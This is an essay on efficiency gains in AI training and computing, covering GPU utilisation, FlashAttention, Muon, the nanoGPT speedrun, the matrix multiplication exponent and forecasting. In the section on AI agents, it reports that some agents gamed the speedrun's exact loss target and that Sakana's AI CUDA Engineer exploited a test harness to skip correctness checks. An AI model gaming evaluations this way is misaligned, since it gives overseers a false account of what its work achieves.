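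A programmer can fuse the ten steps into one that reads each number once, applies all ten changes and writes the result. The sequence then takes 159 microseconds and utilisation rises to 87%. The program is 2.1 times faster, although it does the same operations.

### Utilisation in large training runs

Companies that publish utilisation for large training runs tend to report around 40%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. In 2025, DeepSeek reported about 39% for DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips. Both figures are percentages of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput.

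More recently, Nvidia trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 of its GB300 chips. Each chip did 1,060 trillion operations per second, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. That is 42% of the GB300's peak of about 2,500 trillion with 16-bit numbers, or 21% of its peak of about 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers. In tests with the same model, the speed per chip fell from 1,258 trillion operations per second on texts of 8,000 tokens to 883 trillion on texts of a million tokens.

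If a run has 40% utilisation, perfect software could make it at most 100/40 = 2.5 times faster on that chip at that precision. The realistic limit is lower, because chips have to exchange data and some steps have too little arithmetic to keep the chips busy.

Companies also publish scaling efficiency, which is easy to mistake for utilisation but measures how much faster training gets as chips are added. A program that used only 5% of every chip could scale just as well as one that used far more. In Nvidia's run, tripling the number of chips from 4,096 made training almost three times faster, a scaling efficiency of 98.2%. Google reports 96% for up to 4,096 of its own chips.

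Software still brings frequent gains on existing chips. MLPerf is a public contest in which companies train set models to a fixed quality as fast as they can. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the November 2026 round, software tuning alone made Nvidia's systems 20% to 85% faster, depending on the model, and AMD's about 20% faster. Gains of this size can't continue for long if they come from utilisation. An 85% gain would raise a program's utilisation from 40% to 74%, and a second would take it past 100%.

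### FlashAttention: fewer trips to memory

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, speeds up the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others. The ordinary method computes a table with a score for every pair of tokens, converts each row into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information stored for each token.

For 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 million bytes. A Transformer makes dozens of such tables in every layer. The ordinary program writes the scores to memory, reads them back, writes the weights and reads those back. On an H100, this traffic takes about 160 microseconds per table, while the arithmetic takes about 35 if the comparison uses 128 numbers per token, a common choice.

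FlashAttention never writes the table to main memory. It works through the table in small blocks that fit in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. Each weight is e^s for its score s, divided by the sum of e^s over the whole row, so it can't be computed from one block alone. FlashAttention therefore keeps two running totals for each row, the sum so far and the weighted information so far, and divides the second by the first at the end. To prevent overflow, it subtracts the largest score so far, m, from every exponent. When a later block contains a larger score m′, it multiplies both totals by e^(m − m′) before adding that block. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as the ordinary method's.

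FlashAttention removes almost all the memory traffic, so arithmetic becomes the limit and the step in this example could be up to 4.6 times faster. During training, FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic, because it recomputes blocks of the table when it needs them again. The whole training run gains less than this one step. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a threefold gain in some set-ups and smaller gains in others.

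### Muon: fewer training steps

At each training step, a program computes the gradient, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter, and uses it to adjust the parameters. The optimiser is the rule for turning gradients into adjustments. Muon is an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024 for the contest described below.

A layer's parameters form a matrix, and so does their gradient. A matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength. In a typical gradient, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly follows those few. Muon averages recent gradients, scales the result down, and then makes the strengths nearly equal so that the network also learns from the weak directions.

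Finding the directions exactly would be too slow. Instead, Muon repeats this calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each round leaves the directions unchanged and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.82 and 0.34 after one round, and 0.68 and 0.71 after five. Jordan (2024) reports in *Modded-NanoGPT* that repeated rounds bring the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, and that the remaining differences matter little.

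According to Jordan, Muon reduces the training text needed by about 1.5x and adds under 2% in time. When Muon first appeared in the contest, it cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain of 1.26x. Each step involves slightly more arithmetic, but the model needs fewer steps. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Lower precision: cheaper operations

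Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raises both ceilings of the roofline, because it halves the memory traffic and doubles an H100's peak speed.

Calculations with 8-bit numbers are less accurate. One common 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to but not including 2 (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on) and can't represent anything above 448. Programs therefore give each block of numbers a shared scaling factor, add up products at higher precision, and leave sensitive parts of the network in 16 bits. If rounding still slows learning, extra training steps use up part of the gain.

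Lower precision can make a program faster while reducing its utilisation. A run at 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak does 396 trillion operations per second. If switching to 8 bits makes it 1.5 times faster, it does 593 trillion, which is only 30% of the 8-bit peak.

| Method | Operations per step | Number of steps | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | about the same | the same | rises |
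| Muon | slightly more | fewer | about the same |
| Lower precision | the same, but each is cheaper | the same, if rounding does no harm | can fall, against the new peak |

Of the three, only Muon reduces the total amount of arithmetic.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is close to a controlled experiment on how such gains add up. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters on eight H100s until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. They can't change the text, and they have to submit enough runs to show that the result isn't luck. They can change almost anything else, and the code behind each record is public.

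The clock measures only training, not compiling the program, which takes about five minutes, longer than the training itself. Contestants used a setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added 25 minutes of compiling, until Jordan, who runs the contest, banned it.

The starting point in May 2024 was Andrej Karpathy's program, which took 45 minutes. By June 2026 the record was 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist (2026), a gain of 35x. These are some of the steps on the way:

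| Change | Training time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Larger adjustments tuned to the task, rotary encoding | 45 → 31.4 min | 1.43x |
| Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 1.26x |
| Several changes to the network's design | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 1.47x |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 min | 1.09x |
| Extra connections between layers, other tuning | 10.8 → 8.2 min | 1.32x |
| More 16-bit numbers | 8.2 → 7.8 min | 1.05x |
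| FlexAttention, which skips parts of the attention table | 7.2 → 5.0 min | 1.43x |
| 8-bit output layer, other tuning | 3.4 → 3.1 min | 1.08x |
| Record of June 2026 | 79.7 → 77.3 s | 1.03x |

None of the first 21 records improved on the previous one by as much as 1.5x, and later improvements were smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 that each saved between half a second and 4 seconds, about 28 seconds in all. Changes to the model and its training saved 19 of those seconds, and better engineering saved 9. FlashAttention 3, a newer version of the routine, accounted for 3 seconds.

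The number of training steps fell along with the time. Karpathy's program took 19,560 steps over 10 billion tokens, while the record of November 2024 took 3,242 steps over 1.7 billion, according to BlinkDL, in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*. The record program of March 2026 scheduled about 1,450 steps. (Later programs change the amount of text per step, so these counts are only roughly comparable.)

METR (2026) studied the first 77 records, submitted by 36 people, which together brought a 31x gain by March 2026. One of its researchers used an AI coding assistant to classify each record by how original the idea was and where it came from. Ideas imported from papers or existing software contributed 6.7x, ideas adapted from earlier work 3.0x, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6x. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, used an idea invented for the speedrun, compared with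 a third of the later records. Simple and moderately difficult changes together contributed about 21x.

In a July follow-up, METR (2026) estimated the labour behind the gains by interviewing two leading contestants and using a language model to estimate the other contestants' hours. The total was about 1,650 hours, or roughly $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since January 2025, each 1% improvement had taken around 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The figures are uncertain. For one record, the language model's estimate was 7 hours, but the contestant reported 40.

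### What AI agents added

By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas in these four records as simple or moderately difficult, like most human contributions at the time. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had not been applying one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months.

These records don't show how many attempts failed or how much people helped, so METR ran six language models without human help, starting from the March 2026 program. Each could spend up to $10,000 on thinking and experiments over five days. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. METR estimates that people can make training 1% faster for $2,500, so either gain would have cost less than $4,000 with human work.

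The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Much of the rest came from tricks tied to the exact target, such as stopping training for part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of 3.28. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the timings.

Newer agents do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting program and the human record. The published percentages imply a start of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Prime Intellect also found that agents are very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggle to come up with new ideas and need new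 human records to keep improving. Backlist credits the main contest's June 2026 record to work by the company Recursive on using AI to improve AI.

An agent that searches for faster programs can also find faults in the test used to judge them. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote programs for graphics chips, and claimed that it made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that one of the programs was about three times slower than the original. Sakana admitted that the system had exploited the way the test program handled memory, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers.

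A roofline calculation gives early warning of such errors. If the original program already uses 40% of the chip's arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth, whichever limits it, a new program that runs 100 times faster must have skipped some of the work, legitimately or not.

### Do frequent gains mean a distant optimum?

Frequent improvements don't by themselves show that a program is far from its best. If successive gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half the size of the last, they can continue forever and still compound to only about 1.2x. To judge how much room is left, we need to know how quickly the gains shrink for a given amount of effort.

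In the speedrun, the gains from a given amount of work shrank sharply and then stopped shrinking. The first 19 records made training 14 times faster in seven and a half months, and the next 17 months made it only another 2.4 times faster. METR estimates that a 1% gain cost about $200 in the early phase and $2,500 later. But as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, the cost of each further 1% stayed about the same. If that continued indefinitely, which METR doubts, another tenfold gain would take about 230 improvements of 1%, or 3,700 hours of work. Still, the later records show no sign yet that the contest is close to a limit.

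The early gains were easy because contestants copied methods that others had already developed, so they are weaker evidence about the state of the field. METR estimates that an original improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1% as a copied one. Most of the 31x therefore measures how far one program lagged behind what people already knew. Only the 1.6x from inventions measures improvement on existing knowledge, though adapted ideas contain some invention too.

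Steven Byrnes describes an older disagreement about this. Some people expect researchers to get close to the most efficient version of a method very quickly, after which large gains require a different kind of method. Others expect thousands of person-years of small discoveries to add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first view and thinks the history of language models weakly supports it. The speedrun fits neither view well. Contestants gained more than an order of magnitude with about one person-year of work, but they drew on decades of research by others and are still finding improvements.

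Gains in one program also don't carry over in full to another. Each speedrun record builds on the last, so the gains within the contest multiply, unlike those that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately. But when Jordan applied the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training cost $233, about 2.5 times less than the $576 for Karpathy's version. The same methods had made the small model train about 3.5 times faster. Jordan expects some of the speedrun's techniques not to work at larger scales. Others clearly do, and Karpathy says he took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

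Other gains only recover utilisation lost in the move to a new chip. Karpathy's program took 90 minutes on eight A100s and 45 minutes on eight H100s, a 2x speedup on chips with 3.2 times the peak speed. By the 6 × N × D estimate, utilisation fell from 55% to 35%. Restoring it to 55% would make the program 1.6 times as fast, but Byrnes warns against counting this kind of repair twice. He thinks much of the work on large training runs is of this kind, so a long series of gains could leave utilisation no higher than when it began.

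### Busy chips and unnecessary work

These objections limit what programmers can gain by keeping chips busier. They say little about how much of the work is necessary. The possible speedup on a given chip at a given precision is

(1 / utilisation) × (operations the program does / fewest operations that would do the job)

Utilisation is easy to measure, but nobody knows the fewest operations needed to train a language model, so unnecessary operations become apparent only when someone finds a method that needs fewer. NeRF, for example, used about 40% of its chip, but most of its operations had no effect on the picture.

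The speedrun shows how large the second factor can be even for a program that experts had already tuned. Karpathy's version used FlashAttention and fused steps. Its utilisation was 35%, so fuller use of the chips could have made it at most 2.9 times faster. By February 2025 the record program was 15 times faster and processed 14 times less text, but its utilisation was only 38% by the same estimate. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimated the operations behind each record up to 2026. He likewise found that fuller use of the chips, cheaper operations and everything else that leaves the operation count unchanged contributed only about 1.1x, and that doing fewer operations contributed nearly all the rest.

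Better use of the chips had mattered more in earlier years. Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $50,000, with the $672 cost of Karpathy's 2024 replication. Gundlach attributes roughly 10x of the drop to cheaper hardware and 3x to fewer operations, which leaves about 2.25x for better use of the hardware. The 10x relies on an H100 peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which the chip reaches only with 8-bit numbers or with matrices in which half the entries are zero. At the ordinary 16-bit peak, cheaper hardware accounts for about 5.5x, and the factor left for better use doubles to around 4.5x. Gundlach warns that the prices and the amount of training behind the estimate could be off by a factor of four.

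Over a longer period, everyday gains of both kinds come close to a thousandfold. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training the small GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware between 2019 and the speedrun records of 2026. Gundlach estimates a much smaller saving in cost, about 75x. Their estimates of the yearly fall in the number of operations are closer, at 1.6x to 1.7x.

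## What the large gains have in common and how far computing is from its limits

Most of the thousandfold gains came from removing unnecessary work from programs that few people had tried to make fast. They are therefore better evidence of waste in new or neglected software than in computing as a whole. They don't show how far the best software is from its limit, and for nearly every task the minimum amount of work is still unknown. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because an AI-generated proof in November 2026 settled how fast the minimum number of operations grows with the size of the matrices.

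### Six gains side by side

The table takes one large gain from each area.

| Case | Gain | Held fixed | Main cause | Earlier work on the baseline | At larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering into 200 groups | 1,191x for the main phase | data and, roughly, quality | fewer operations | three decades of use and study | grows with the number of groups |
| Teaching a simulated figure to run (Brax) | about 1,000x | score reached | fuller use of a faster chip | a standard set-up with little tuning | mostly disappears if the network is large |
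| 3D scenes (NeRF to Instant-NGP) | 5,800–11,500x | average picture quality | fewer operations | almost none | later methods reach about 950x on harder scenes |
| Weather forecasts (IFS to AIFS) | about 1,000x in energy | accuracy for large-scale weather | longer steps learned from data, coarser grid | about 50 years | smaller if the user needs local detail |
| Language-model training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3,360x | pretraining loss | fewer operations | very little on large LSTMs | grows with compute |
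| Price per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle | 228,000x | approximate test score | fewer samples, shorter reasoning, cheaper tokens | none, as it was a costly demonstration | uncertain on harder tests |

In four of the six cases, the baseline was new, untuned or hypothetical. For example, no one has trained an LSTM that matches a language model from 2023, so that comparison relies on extrapolation.

Stricter comparisons shrink most of the gains. The weather network's lead falls to roughly 25x to 50x against a physics-based model on the same grid, and the price of solving a puzzle fell 1,300x when measured from o3 preview's cheaper setting. The 3D gain shrinks least, because newer chips contributed only about 2x of it.

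Several of the multipliers also vary with the size of the problem, so whether one reaches a thousand depends partly on the size at which someone chose to measure it. Sharing totals between the candidate swaps makes the main phase of clustering about 150 times faster with 200 groups, but only 7 or 8 times faster with 10. The Transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM is 14x in a tiny training run and 1,400x in a large one.

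When the baseline is strong and the approach stays the same, gains are usually small. Hand-tuned matrix multiplication code was barely faster than Intel's library. Among the fluid-flow networks that passed McGreivy and Hakim's audit, those with a speedup in their headline claims were 2 to 5 times faster than good conventional solvers. Ideas invented for the nanoGPT speedrun contributed a 1.6x gain.

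Clustering and weather forecasting are the exceptions, since people had worked on both baselines for decades. The weather gain came from a different approach, while the clustering gain came mainly from no longer repeating the same sums. Clustering programs had repeated those sums for 30 years, so long use doesn't guarantee that a program is efficient.

### How soon people reach the ceiling

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a dispute over whether an approach soon reaches a limit that only a new approach can raise, or keeps improving for a long time through many small discoveries. Byrnes favours the first view and loosely associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In 2018, Christiano imagined giving graduate students from 1990 the computers, data and general software of 2017, and thought it plausible that 20 good ones could nearly match the state of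 the art in three years. If 60 person-years could replace 27 years of research, most of the field's progress must have come from better hardware, data and tools, and few of its ideas can have been hard to find. Byrnes's own claim is weaker, because he allows that some new approaches may be very hard to discover.

The history of 3D reconstruction is consistent with efficiency gains reaching a ceiling early. Training time fell several thousandfold in 22 months, then by a factor of only 2.0 to 2.4 a year on a fixed chip. Utilisation in large training runs is also consistent with an early ceiling. A commenter on Byrnes's essay collected published figures of 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for a run on about 12,000 chips in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers were trying to raise utilisation throughout, but much of their effort went into coping with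 larger numbers of chips.

Other cases are consistent with gains continuing for a long time before they reach a limit. Some programs for mixed integer programming roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware, which they couldn't have done if they had reached a limit early. In the nanoGPT speedrun, each further 1% cut in training time took about the same amount of work, even while the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If the limit for clustering had been easy to reach, somebody would have removed the repeated sums in the 1990s.

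Reinforcement learning partly supports both views. For years, standard libraries left graphics chips mostly idle, so training ran much slower than the hardware allowed. But small teams removed much of the waste with known programming techniques, which suggests that the improvements weren't hard to find once somebody looked.

The labour behind the speedrun is a rough test of the numbers. By METR's estimates, the first 31x of speedup would have taken at most 13,200 hours, or about seven person-years, even if every improvement had been original. That is far less than thousands of person-years. However, the original ideas in the contest were small, and their inventors already had the Transformer and modern software, so we can infer little from this estimate about how much work it would take to find another Transformer.

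Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new approach. If the Transformer is one, language models made a single leap followed by modest gains, as the early-ceiling view predicts. If it is an improvement to an existing approach, neural networks that predict text, then that approach gained more than a thousandfold after researchers had already worked on it for years. Defenders of the early-ceiling view can call any large gain a new approach afterwards, so the view is testable only if they say in advance what would count as one.

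Even so, it is a better description of chip use than of the amount of work programs do. People have found ways to greatly reduce that work decades after a method appeared.

### Do improvements to the Transformer multiply to 1000x?

In late 2024, AI forecasters argued online about a version of the long-climb view. One of them claimed that the improvements published since the Transformer appeared in 2017 add up to an efficiency gain of well over 1000x. The improvements listed included better selection of training text, new optimisers, new nonlinear functions inside the network, FlashAttention, lower precision and better ways of dividing work between chips.

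The main critic replied that half the list doesn't affect how much training compute a model needs, and that many gains seen in small experiments disappear in larger ones or overlap with each other. The critic also proposed a test:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using a conservative design. Suppose this design was 5 times as efficient as the original Transformer.
2. If all the published improvements together give 1000x, a team that used them all would be 1,000/5 = 200 times as efficient as Meta.
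3. That team could match Llama with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This takes about six weeks on 128 H100s and would have cost about $300,000.

Many capable teams had that much money but couldn't afford a run like Meta's, so they had a strong reason to try, yet none had succeeded. Yi-Lightning, an unusually cheap Chinese model, used ten times the target compute, and the critic still thought it slightly less capable than Llama. The leading companies could also have combined the published methods with much more compute, but their models were not far ahead of Llama.

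The first forecaster conceded that the 1000x figure might be wrong and agreed that no company seemed to have secret methods worth more than about 2x. But the forecaster wanted to count anything that reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability, including training after pretraining, while the critic mainly counted savings in pretraining.

On the broader measure, a model nearly passed the test within a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores about 85% on MMLU, within a few points of Llama 3.1 405B. Its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 130 times less than Llama's. If the original Transformer would need 5 times as much compute as Llama, as assumed, then gpt-oss-20b took about 650 times less than the original Transformer would.

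But gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, which Llama did not do by default, and its developers could use much larger models to produce training text. Neither is an improvement to the Transformer. For pretraining loss, Gundlach and colleagues' account implies a gain of only about 10x from everything after the early Transformer, including the corrected balance between model size and amount of training text. The published improvements therefore fall far short of 1000x for predicting text, though the wider set of changes may come fairly close for passing tests.

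### The least energy a calculation can use

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a computer needs, whatever program it runs. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 65 °C (338 kelvin), the minimum is 3.24 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

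For comparison, the version of the H100 that draws 350 watts does 378 trillion operations per second in its faster 32-bit mode.

1. Each operation uses 350 / (378 × 10^12) = 9.3 × 10^−13 joules.
2. Suppose that each operation has to erase 128 bits. The minimum is then 128 × 3.24 × 10^−21 = 4.1 × 10^−19 joules.
3. The chip uses about 2.2 million times the minimum.

If energy efficiency kept doubling every 2.6 years, closing this gap would take 21 doublings, or about 55 years.

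The 128 bits are a guess, and the size of the gap depends on that guess. An ordinary multiplication circuit contains thousands of logic gates, most of which discard information whenever they operate. If an operation erases 5,000 bits, the gap is about 57,000x. A real chip also can't run close to the limit, because it has to move data over wires and needs enough energy per bit to keep random heat from causing errors. A chip that used 1,000 times the 128-bit minimum would still be about 2,200 times as efficient as the H100.

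The limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it can use less energy. Such machines are still experimental.

A programmer with an H100 cannot narrow the Landauer gap. It measures how much more energy-efficient future chips could be, and it would be just as large if every program on today's chips were perfect.

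### What people learn from

Human learning gives some idea of how much training a capable mind needs. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20, or roughly 300 million tokens. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. People also learn from sight, sound and touch, but those who are blind from birth still learn to reason, so sight can't explain the whole difference.

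The gap in computation is much smaller and may not exist. Estimates of how many operations per second would match the brain commonly range from 10^13 to 10^17. A middle value of 10^15 comes to 6 × 10^23 operations over 20 years, or 630 million seconds.

| Resource | Person, to age 20 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 300 million tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 50,000x |
| Computation | 6 × 10^23 operations (6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25) | 4 × 10^25 operations | about 60x (0.6x to 6,000x) |
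| Energy | 3,500 kWh | 20 million kWh | about 5,600x |

The energy row uses 20 watts for the brain, and 700 watts and 40% utilisation for each H100. It combines the efficiency of the brain's learning with that of its hardware, so it doesn't measure waste in software.

By the middle estimate, the brain does nearly 900 times as much computation per token as Llama did in training. People may learn from so little text partly because they process it more thoroughly, much as EfficientZero did with its two hours of Atari play. An AI developer who copied this would need less data but not necessarily less compute.

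The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, and Llama had to learn facts from far more fields than any person knows. Newer models have narrowed the gap. Training gpt-oss-20b took about half as many operations as the middle estimate for a person and about 40 times the energy under the same assumptions, not counting the compute behind any larger models it learned from. It beats most people on academic tests but can't do everything a 20-year-old can. The comparison with people is good evidence that AI could learn from much less data, but weak evidence that training could take a thousandth of the compute.

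### A proven minimum for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks, and mathematicians have spent over 50 years studying how few operations it needs. The textbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Strassen's method of 1969 lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and by mid-2026 its successors had reached about 2.371. The lowest possible exponent is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

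In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable for matrix multiplication. Several mathematicians have since proved this in other ways. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit method that gets as close to 9/4 as desired.

Pass starts from polynomials, which a computer stores as lists of coefficients. Suppose that a program has to multiply one polynomial, A, by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c+1₎. It first forms the c combinations P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then multiplies A by each. When it shifts the results and adds them, the middle terms cancel:

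A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + … = AP₁ − z^c × AP₍c+1₎

If c is large enough, the two remaining products occupy separate parts of the list, so the program can read off both and then recover the others by subtraction. It can also use the empty space between those two products for part of one more product. It therefore gets c + 2 results from c multiplications, although the polynomials it multiplies are slightly longer.

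Pass repeats this trick in many variables to compound the saving, then turns the result into a method for multiplying matrices. It can achieve any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10, this is 2.367, just below the old record. With c = 100, it is 2.26, and it approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4 as c grows.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that methods built from these ingredients can't go below 9/4, but leaves open whether other methods could. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier explains that the proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

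The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

Outside researchers then noticed that the theorem about lists was itself a breakthrough. It shows that the work needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list, on circuits made of the same kind of logic gates as a chip. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that all minimums previously proved for this type of problem grew only in proportion to the input, despite decades of attempts to do better. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thinks this result could matter more than the one about matrices. The long failure to prove such minimums helps explain why estimates of how much more efficient software could become have had to rely on comparisons with brains or other programs.

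### Why chips won't become a thousand times faster

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the textbook method takes 10^12 multiplications, while n^(9/4) is only 10^9. This is a gap of 1,000x.

| Method | Exponent | n^exponent for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 10^12 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 blocks | 2.79 | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| Record before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 3 × 10^9 |
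| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10^9 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, and those of the newest methods are far too large for practical use. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", the usual term for a method that would be useful only on impossibly large problems. No known method comes near the proven minimum of 5 × 10^8 multiplications at this size.

Practical methods save much less. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) multiplies 4 × 4 blocks with 48 multiplications, where the textbook method uses 64. But it also needs 204 other operations, compared with 48 additions in the textbook method. Applied recursively to n × n matrices, it takes about 7.4 × n^2.79 operations, while the textbook method takes about 2n³. For n = 10,000, the textbook method takes 1.8 times as many operations as the basic version and 2.4 times as many as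 the best variant. For n below roughly 540, the basic version takes more operations than the textbook method.

Graphics chips can run Strassen's method too. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a program that applies it up to four levels deep. Four levels reduce the multiplications by at most 1.7x, and the extra additions offset part of that saving.

Moving data to and from memory would limit the gain even if arithmetic took no time. An H100 needs about 2 milliseconds to multiply two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers at its peak speed. Reading the matrices and writing the result takes 0.18 milliseconds, so no method could make this multiplication more than about 11 times faster on that chip unless the matrices were already in its fast memory.

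Fast matrix multiplication methods also lose accuracy. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) cites a proof that any method meeting a strong standard for rounding errors needs on the order of n³ operations. In its tests, a simple version of Strassen's method failed the strictest accuracy grade. Neural networks tolerate some rounding error, but developers have already used much of that tolerance by switching to 8-bit numbers.

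The new minimum applies only to computing the exact product of two arbitrary matrices. Developers of a neural network need it to predict well, and they can choose a design that requires fewer or smaller products. Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their matrix products, and Instant-NGP replaced most of the products in NeRF with table look-ups. The proof therefore sets no minimum on the computation needed to train a language model or reconstruct a scene.

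## What large gains do to forecasts based on compute

Many forecasters of AI progress estimate how much effective compute an ability will need, then work out when developers will have that much. A thousandfold gain in training efficiency would bring that date forward by one to six years, on most estimates of how fast compute and methods already improve. Uncertainty about the ordinary yearly gain can move the date just as far, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that this gain has recently risen.

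### What a thousandfold jump is worth in years

If physical compute grows c-fold a year and better methods bring an a-fold gain a year, effective compute after t years is

E(t) = E(0) × (c × a)^t

If the training compute of notable models keeps growing 4.1x a year and better methods multiply its effect by 3 each year, effective compute grows 12.3x a year. If an ability needs 10^30 FLOP of effective compute and the largest run so far has 10^26, closing the 10,000x gap takes ln(10,000)/ln(12.3) = 3.7 years. A method found now that needs a thousandth of the compute would cut the gap to 10x, which takes 0.9 years to close, so the ability would arrive about 2.8 years sooner.

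In general, the jump saves ln(1000)/ln(c × a) years.

| Yearly gain from methods | Years saved if compute stays constant | Years saved if compute grows 4.1x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| 3x | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 6x | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 10x | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 60x | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The middle column also gives the number of years of ordinary algorithmic progress that the jump is equal to. The faster methods and compute already improve, the less difference a jump makes to the date. (The 60x is MIRI's highest estimate of catch-up progress, so the last row applies to developers who follow the leaders.)

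Assuming the wrong yearly rate can throw a forecast off as much as an unforeseen breakthrough. A forecaster who assumes efficiency gains of 3x a year when the actual rate is 10x will be off by a factor of 1000 after 5.7 years. Anson Ho's 80% range for the yearly gain runs from 2x to 50x, and compounding makes the two ends differ by a factor of 1000 after just over two years.

Not every thousandfold gain belongs in the formula. Faster robot simulators and weather networks don't make language models more efficient to train. A speedup from newer chips is already included in c, and reducing the compute a model uses to answer doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it. The measured trend of 3x a year also includes past jumps. It covers the period in which the Transformer replaced the LSTM, so a forecaster who keeps that rate and adds another invention of the same size counts some of the progress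 twice.

### Whether a lull follows the jump

The formula assumes that methods go on improving at the old rate after a jump. A standard economic model of research gives a different answer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the rate of algorithmic progress as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the best methods and E is the compute developers spend on experiments. A positive β means improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

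With β = 1, for example, the yearly increase in A depends only on experiments and not on how high A already is. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows 3.5x a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. It gains 2.5 in the first year. If a jump lifts A to 1,000 at the start, the first year still adds only 2.5, or 0.25%. After five and a half years, A would be about 1,000 without the jump and about 2,000 with it. The jump brings years of progress early, but percentage growth is then slow for several years. A smaller β makes this lull milder.

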